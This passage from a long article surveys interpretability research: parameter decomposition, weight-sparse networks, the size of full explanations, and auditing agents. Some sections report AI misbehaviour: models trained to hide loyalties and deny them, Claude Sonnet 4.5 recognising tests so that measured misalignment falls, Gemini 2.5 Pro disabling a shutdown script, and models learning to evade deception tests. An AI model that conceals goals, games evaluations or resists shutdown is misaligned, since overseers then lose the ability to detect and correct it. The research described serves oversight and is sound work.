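Training adds structure that these methods do not yet handle. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random parameters. In a 2026 overview, Mike Winer of ARC wrote that the centre did not fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure. Winer's best guess is that an explanation of such structure will be a series of programs. The shortest might be the code that trained the network, which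 takes a very long time to run, and each longer program would run faster.

ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director calls this a bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training, and puts its chance of success at less than 50%.

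## Decomposing or training networks for short descriptions

A size–error curve depends on the network and on the parts used to describe it, and researchers can change both. Some networks become easier to describe as a side effect of training. Adversarial training reduced the size of circuits in GPT-2 small, and longer training made it easier to extract automata from recurrent networks. Other methods are designed to produce short descriptions, either by splitting a trained network's parameters into simple parts or by training a network to be simple.

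### Splitting the parameters

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network using a second network with a different design. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead split up the network's own parameters. They look for parameter components, P₁ to P_C, which are lists of the same length as the full parameter list θ and add up to it. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if many neurons in several layers contribute to it. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

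Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains the components to reduce three losses:

faithfulness = MSE(θ, P₁ + … + P_C)

minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l rank(P_(c,l))

MSE is the mean squared difference. κ(x) is the sum of the components that matter most on input x, which APD identifies using gradient-based estimates. D measures how far the output with κ(x) is from the output with all of θ. In the third loss, s_c(x) is 1 if component c is included in κ(x) and 0 otherwise, and P_(c,l) is the component's contribution to weight matrix l.

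The third loss is a proxy for description length. A matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r can be written with r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For example, a 768 by 3,072 matrix normally takes 2.4 million numbers, but only 3,840 if its rank is one. The sum of the active components' ranks therefore approximates how much parameter information the network uses on one input. MDL-SAE applies the same principle to activations. Because rank changes in jumps, APD trains on a smooth substitute calculated from the singular values.

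Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network compresses five input values, most of them usually zero, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each column of its two-by-five weight matrix handles one input value. APD found five components, each pointing in almost exactly the same direction as one column (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but about 11% too small. Singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. The five columns contain the same ten numbers as the matrix, so the description of the whole network is no shorter. The description is shorter for an input with one nonzero value, which needs only a single column.

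A second toy network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + max(0, x). APD found a component for each function, even though the functions share neurons. Removing half of the components, but none of those for the active inputs, usually changed the output very little. Some components also computed part of a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

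### From toy networks to a language model

APD is impractical for larger networks because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more stable method, which also avoids making the components too small. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A second network, the selector, looks at the activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current token. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

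m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact. A piece with g = 0 can be absent, partly present or fully present, and the output should be the same in every case.

Without this requirement, a decomposition could act as a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training input. Random values of r turn these pieces on for the wrong inputs, which corrupts the output.

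However, random values rarely hit on the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that adjusts r to do as much damage as possible. Their method, VPD, also penalizes one piece that is active half of the time more heavily than a pair of pieces that are each active a quarter of the time. They justify this penalty by description length, arguing that frequently used pieces need more bits of precision because a rounding error in a piece does harm every time the piece is active.

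They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the decomposition used 9,972, with an average of 205 active on each token. The dimensions of the model and the selector imply these sizes:

| Item | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices that VPD decomposed | 28 million |
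| All 9,972 pieces | 15 to 38 million |
| The 205 pieces active on one token | 0.3 to 0.8 million |
| The selector | about 540 million |

The ranges arise because a piece has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The full list of pieces is about as long as the weights, while the part used on one token is 36 to 90 times shorter. Specifying which 205 pieces are active takes about 1,440 more bits. The selector is eight times the size of the whole model. Someone who has the model could test pieces by removing them, but a self-contained explanation would have to include the selector or something that does the same job.

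The match with the original depends on what happens to the inactive pieces:

| Pieces included | Loss | Training compute that gives the original model the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Inactive pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 10% on the compute measure when it replaced a single layer, whereas VPD replaces the attention and MLP matrices of every layer. But the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

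The adversary reveals larger errors. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, it raised the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83. The divergence reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete resistance to such attacks, because an adversary can add up tiny interference from many idle pieces that would never matter in practice. But they think much greater resistance is possible.

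Resistance matters for combining explanations because an explanation of one prompt leaves out pieces that an explanation of another needs. The two can be merged only if the added pieces do no harm on the first prompt. Resistance also affects an explanation's size. For the prompt "< u , v", 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket when all others were absent, but this circuit failed completely when an adversary chose which other pieces to switch on. For the shorter prompt "< u", a circuit selected to withstand an adversary had 162 pieces.

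Unlike sparse autoencoders, VPD did not keep splitting its pieces as more became available. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), with about the same error and the same number active. Reducing the error would therefore require allowing more active pieces or improving the method.

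When each method replaced all the MLPs, VPD also increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is, but those transcoders did worse on measures they had not been trained for.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, extended parameter decomposition to larger models with a simpler method. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

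minimise E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

Here h is an activation from a small sample of text. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece that reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. There is no selector, so each piece can act on any input.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The second experiment raised the size of the largest model decomposed whole from 67 million to 124 million parameters. When the methods matched the original model's loss equally well, circuits from Yan and colleagues' method generally needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a variant of VPD. They used the variant because the original VPD did not match the model closely enough in their single-matrix tests.

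When they replaced all 48 matrices, the errors added up, so they retrained the nonzero entries to predict text. This retraining rewards good predictions, even ones GPT-2 would not have made, so the retrained model may differ from GPT-2 in ways that can't be seen from its loss.

### The cost of interpreting the parts

Splitting a network into simpler parts creates more connections to describe, and the parts may be hard to understand. The compositional description length of Gauderis and colleagues adds up all these costs:

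total = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first term is the length of the diagram that shows how the parts connect, and the second is the length needed to specify what each part computes. Both depend only on the model and the chosen decomposition. The third is the length needed to describe how to translate the parts into concepts that a particular reader understands. If a split saves 2,000 bits on the first two terms but adds 3,000 to the third, the total rises by 1,000 bits, so the split is not worth making.

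Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest description of the resulting explanation is never longer than this total, because the model's parts, their wiring and the translation are enough to derive the explanation. The total is only an upper bound, so a decomposition with a total of 10,000 bits may still have a shorter explanation than one with a total of 8,000. The theorem also doesn't give the rate at which the length grows as the permitted error shrinks, and there is no standard way to measure the third term.

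They suggest avoiding the last problem by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. Any change that shortens the first two terms then also avoids raising the third. But choosing this code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret.

VPD favors rank-one pieces that are rarely active, which is one guess at such a code. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They also note that a short description of the parameters in use is not the same as a short description of the computation. For example, two pieces may each take few numbers to write down but interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through the same neuron.

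### Training networks to be describable

An early method for training describable networks used decision trees. In *Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability* (2018), Mike Wu and colleagues fitted a tree to a network's predictions and added to the network's loss a penalty proportional to the average number of tests the tree makes per input. Since this number has no useful gradient, they trained a small second network to estimate it from the first network's parameters. On medical tasks involving sepsis and HIV, the resulting networks had simpler trees than networks trained with standard penalties on large parameters, with no loss of accuracy. The penalty does not account for how closely the tree matches the network, so fidelity has to be measured separately.

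Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and reduced the number over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

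The models learned to write Python code. For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss, replacing everything outside it with averages. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. The ratio was similar at every target loss, so reducing the error further still required about the same proportional increase in size.

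The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end. Each edge is a single weight, whereas each of the thousands of edges in GPT-2's indirect-object circuits carries hundreds of numbers, so the edge counts are not comparable.

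Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to get the nesting depth wrong. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unusual inputs is better evidence of internal faithfulness than a match on the inputs used to find the circuit.

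The researchers picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other texts. Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect what the full model computes.

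### Scale and cost

Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The extra width adds little to the description length. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, and doubling the total number of weights adds one more bit for each.

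But a fixed description length restricts how much a model can learn, and Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the same limit as unsolved.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits how many MLP neurons can be active at once, and reports a power law in which a moderate increase in width makes up for extreme sparsity. The limit reduces the number of active neurons for each token but leaves their weights dense.

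Small circuits for chosen tasks also leave most of a model's weights unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights on general text. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to cover at most half of all tokens. Restoring the weight on those tokens had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to hold reliably on new text.

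| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights tested in the best model had no rule that passed. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

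### Is it the same model?

A more basic objection to training describable networks is that people use different ones. Rudin proposes using the describable model instead, which can work for a medical classifier. For the most capable language models, the extra compute required rules this out, as Gao and colleagues concede. Researchers can then learn about a deployed model from a weight-sparse one only if the two work in similar ways.

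Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. They tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as much as two dense models trained from different random starting points do. Both kinds also make the same mistake with long lists. Gao and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by trying to link the internal steps of the two kinds of model.

They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of translators, called a bridge, before every attention and MLP layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. The training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for producing the dense model's output. With eight attention and MLP layers in total, there are 256 ways to choose a model for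 each layer, but the training covers only hybrids that switch once.

The researchers then changed one value at a time in the sparse model and carried each change over to a four-layer dense model. Changing the value that represents the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect, making the model more likely to treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True". These tests of two hand-picked values in a small model show that the dense model responds to changes carried over from the sparse one, but they don't rule out that it also reaches the same answer in other ways.

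Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model's explanation, however short and clear, therefore omits any part of the dense model's activations that the bridge fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less computing, but the explanation would cover only the kinds of input chosen for training.

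## Whether a frontier model can be explained in full

Nobody has come close to explaining a frontier model in full. The largest network that ARC considers more or less understood has 32 parameters, and a frontier model may have trillions. Whether anyone can close that gap depends partly on what a full explanation is for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several reasons to study a model's internals, such as monitoring it, modifying it and predicting what it will do. People who speak of "full interpretability" may have any of four goals in mind, and these need very different coverage:

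| Goal | What the explanation has to cover | What someone has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce all behaviour | every output on every input, including memorised facts | nothing, if a program can run it |
| List every mechanism | every part that affects any output, and how the parts interact | the whole list, to check each mechanism |
| Answer any question on demand | everything that a question might concern | the part that bears on the question |
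| Rule out one kind of harmful computation | that computation, and enough about the rest to show that it does not occur there | the evidence for both |

A model's parameter file already reproduces all of its behaviour, so another explanation that does the same is useful only if it is shorter or easier to follow. It can only be so short, because it has to include the facts the model has memorised. A list of the model's mechanisms can leave out the facts themselves, for example by recording that a layer stores the founding dates of universities without giving the dates. But it has to include backup mechanisms that almost never affect the output.

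Nobody has to write out the whole explanation in advance to answer questions about a model, because a program could work out the relevant part when someone asks. Ruling out a harmful computation, such as a plan to deceive users, seems to require the least explanation, since most of a model probably has nothing to do with deception.

### Whether the whole manual has to be short

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory, and that these aims are incompatible. They doubt that anyone could distil a file of several terabytes into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be made far smaller and more efficient. They also expect a compressed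 explanation to lose the edge cases, where the risks often are.

They are surely right about the paragraph. But people use many documents that nobody holds in mind as a whole, such as a country's tax law or the source code of an operating system. They look up the passage they need. A manual for a model could work the same way, with edge cases on pages that people read only when they need them, so only the part being read would have to be short.

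The part of a model active on one token may still be too long. In VPD's small language model, the pieces active on one token were 36 to 90 times shorter than the weights. At the same ratio, the active part of a model with 5 trillion parameters would contain 55 to 140 billion numbers per token. The ratio may well improve in larger models, but nobody has measured it there.

The reader also has to find the right passage. The selector that does this in VPD was eight times the size of the model. A person would probably start from summaries instead, but a summary can omit the edge case that should have sent the reader to the detailed pages. The tradeoff between size and error then reappears in the summaries, even if the full manual is complete.

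The argument that a short explanation would give us a smaller model is weaker. An explanation that reproduces all of a model's behaviour can replace the model, but it may be far too slow to use, as the model's training code would be.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, so studying the parts separately may reveal little. Their approach can help people steer a model, for example towards honesty, but it does not try to list every mechanism.

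### What ten terabytes would cost to read

A participant in an online exchange about one interpretability research agenda estimated that a full manual for a network could not be much smaller than the network itself, so a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes. Using concepts that people already have might make the manual a hundred times shorter.

The first figure is plausible for an exact manual if the model is full of memorised facts. Small transformers trained on random data stored about 3.5 bits in each 16-bit parameter. At that rate, a 10-terabyte model could hold 2.2 terabytes of facts, all of which an exact manual would have to include. The manual need not exceed 10 terabytes, the size of the parameter file. It could be shorter if the model held fewer facts or the reader accepted some errors.

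The reply in the same exchange was that AIs would do most of the work of explaining the model, and that the accuracy needed depends on what the explanation is for. Auditing a model for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of it, while methods that must keep working when developers train against them might require explaining nearly all of it.

At six bytes per word, 10 terabytes of text is about 1.7 trillion words, which would take a person over 12,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words per minute. For a language model, it is roughly two trillion tokens. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give the August 2026 price of Anthropic's Claude Opus as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written.

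| Manual | One person reading nonstop | Tokens | Price for Claude Opus to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | 12,700 years | 2 trillion | $10 million |
| 100 gigabytes (a hundredfold saving) | 127 years | 20 billion | $100,000 |
| 10 megabytes (0.0001% of the first) | under 5 days | 2 million | $10 |

A company that builds frontier models could afford even the manual in the first row. Having the same model write it would cost about $50 million for the text alone.

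The price rises steeply if the reader has to notice connections between distant passages. Suppose the reader can take in a million tokens at a time, enough for two passages of half a million tokens each. The manual contains 4 million such passages, which form about 8 trillion pairs. Reading every pair together at $5 each would cost $40 trillion. A good index would make most of these comparisons unnecessary, but whoever compiles the index must already know which parts of the network interact.

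Working out what an explanation should say also takes experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for explaining circuits, which made an average of 14.2 calls to its experimental tools for each attention head or MLP. At that rate, describing the 30 million latents in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take over 400 million calls.

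### Whether AI readers get it right

An AI agent that explains circuits is useful only if its conclusions are correct. This is easiest to check on a network that researchers already understand. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The agent received each circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. It observed each component, guessed what the component did, and tested the guess by changing the component's activations.

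The best of four language models chose the right role from five options for 79% of the 163 components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. Another model described the whole task correctly for 83% of the circuits. Written descriptions of single components did worse, with a top score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These circuits had only two components on average. If mistakes were independent, an agent that is right 79% of the time would label all 26 heads of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit correctly about once in 460 attempts.

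The stronger models usually made sensible guesses but tested them badly. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Khan and colleagues therefore consider reliable validation the main obstacle. Better models may remove much of this obstacle, since skills like writing working code have improved quickly.

There is no known program to compare an explanation of a frontier model with. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations of six circuits with those researchers had published, and at first the agent seemed competitive. But Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, had apparently memorised at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial cues.

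The published answers were also unreliable. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagrees with a published answer may therefore be right.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no human answer. Components with the same function should be interchangeable, so if an agent describes two heads in the same way, one should be able to replace the other. This check can expose a bad grouping of components, but not an agent that groups two heads correctly and then misdescribes both.

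#### Finding hidden behaviour

A more practical test is whether an AI reader can find something that a model hides. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses.

The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, without using the target's internals. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped on some of the easier targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target.

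Part of the problem was that the agent failed to use accurate clues that some tools produced. It rarely called the tool, could not pick the clue out of the noise, or did not turn the clue into a hypothesis. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might have done better.

Karvonen and colleagues did use stronger readers, and studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters to a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had caused the error.

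They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each proposed edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's activations. They tried sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in English, and none of the three improved its predictions. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

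The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But one of the English-language tools stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A manual with the same gap would list what is active in the model but not what causes what. The test allowed only a few queries to existing tools, so a manual that described causes might still help.

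Having an AI reader predict the results of experiments is a good way to check it, because anyone with access to the model can run the experiments and see whether the predictions were right. This check covers only inputs that somebody thinks to try, so it can miss behaviour that depends on a secret phrase.

### The part left unexplained

An explanation of 0.0001% of a 10-terabyte model would fill 10 megabytes. One person could read that in a week or two of long days, but the hard part is choosing which 10 megabytes to read.

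Researchers can find a harmful mechanism, if one exists, with very little understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

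If the rate had stayed at zero, the model might have been well behaved, or it might have recognised tests in another way that the subtraction left intact. Networks often have such alternatives, like the backup name movers in GPT-2. Finding no problem in a small part of the model is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

The same difficulty affects answers on demand. One commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that a perfectly reliable answer to even one question requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. That argument has to cover the whole model, even if the answer is short.

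Checking a random sample of the remainder can still miss a harmful mechanism. Suppose a manual divides a model into 10 million parts, and an auditor examines 100,000 of them at random and finds none that contributes to deception. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 100,000 parts do. That still allows for about 300 such parts in the model, and researchers have found much smaller circuits in language models. An auditor who examines parts one at a time could also miss a mechanism whose parts all look harmless.

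ARC takes a stricter approach and never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network outputs either 0 or 1, and someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. By ordinary statistics, the average output is probably close to 1. If ARC's method started from an estimate of 0 and had no structural reason for the pattern, it would count those hundred outputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs. ARC aims to break a model into simple pieces that cannot work together towards a bad outcome.

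One option is to delete the unexplained remainder and use only the explained part. This removes any mechanism in the remainder, but it can greatly reduce performance, as it did when VPD's small language model ran without its inactive pieces. Another option is to prove that the remainder can have only a small effect, but worst-case bounds become useless as errors build up from layer to layer.

Analysis of the finished network might fail. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond the program's outputs. ARC notes that the same could happen to a model's parameters, and therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. This is a worst case, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to scramble a network so completely. But because it is possible, no general method is guaranteed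 to find every mechanism from the parameters alone.

### Principles before parts

Some researchers think it is too early to ask how long a full explanation would be. One compares us to a seventeenth-century scholar who sees a Toyota Corolla. The scholar has no use yet for a list of every plate and cable, and would gain far more from a basic account of the combustion engine. Similarly, nobody knows how to write a program that talks like GPT-4 without training it on data. A sketch of such a program would be progress even if it matched GPT-4 poorly.

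Others replied that such a sketch may not exist. It may be impossible to explain how GPT-4 talks without first explaining many of its parts accurately. Or a short sketch may exist but teach little, while an illuminating account may be enormous. One of them asked how much performance the sketch could lose, on how wide a range of abilities, and how many lines of code it could have. Answering these questions means choosing a point on the size–error curve.

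A modest test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to rewrite one of the tiny language models trained on simple children's stories as readable code. One participant guessed that the result would be tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. One such model, with a single layer, has 21 million parameters, which take up 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so if that guess is right, the code would save little or no space.

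The comparison with the car is strongest where one principle recurs many times. A reader who understands combustion needs a much shorter description of any particular engine. But a mechanic who knows how engines work in general still has to inspect this car to find out whether somebody has cut its brake line. Similarly, general principles could make a model's manual shorter and easier to read, but they could not alone rule out a harmful mechanism in that particular model.

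### What the research groups are aiming for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already concluded that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

One of the team's reasons is that sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Another is that when researchers remove part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. A third is that models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so their behaviour depends on much more than one pass through the network. The team thinks networks have some understandable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect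 performance. It is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained.

The team also came to doubt the measurements. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error of sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents, but could not tell how useful it was to lower the error without eliminating it. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders, which were good at revealing unexpected concepts inside a model. However, classifiers built on them mostly failed to generalise better than simpler ones.

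The team now starts with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. After they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging research by tasks like this one. The team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and thinks some researchers should keep pursuing it.

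Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, defends the more ambitious goal. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the results together can mislead, whereas a programmer with a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects a real understanding of why a safety method works to carry over better to future models, or at least to give some warning before the method fails.

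One demanding test replaces a model's activations with values calculated from people's descriptions of them and checks whether the model still performs well. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress to measure, but it also shows how far the field is from a full explanation. The next target is only an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Weight-sparse training, which Gao helped develop, cannot itself reach frontier size, but Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will make larger ones easier to explain.

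Much of the disagreement is about what happens when developers act on what they find. If they train a model until a partial test no longer detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way the test misses. One commenter on Gao's essay sees this as the main limit on partial methods and hopes that fuller understanding would be harder to evade. Another commenter replied that a person cannot hold in mind all the detail a model has absorbed from the world, and that anyone who settles for good but imperfect answers is already doing what Google DeepMind recommends.

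In its published aims, Anthropic is ambitious but does not promise a complete explanation. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes Anthropic's research as laying a foundation. The immediate problem was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, and scaling up was to come later. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic about having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. As Hendrycks and Hiscott note, an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. When Anthropic published its sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, it acknowledged that finding all of the model's features with the same methods would take far more computing than training the model had.

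ARC is the least strict about length, and accepts an explanation as large as the network itself because an algorithm will process it. That algorithm also receives the network's parameters, so the explanation only has to point out structure in the network, not reproduce the network. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

*Returning to ARC* holds that a full explanation of a model like GPT-5.6 very likely exists in principle. If finding it takes as much computing as training the model, the total computing doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. *Returning to ARC* gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
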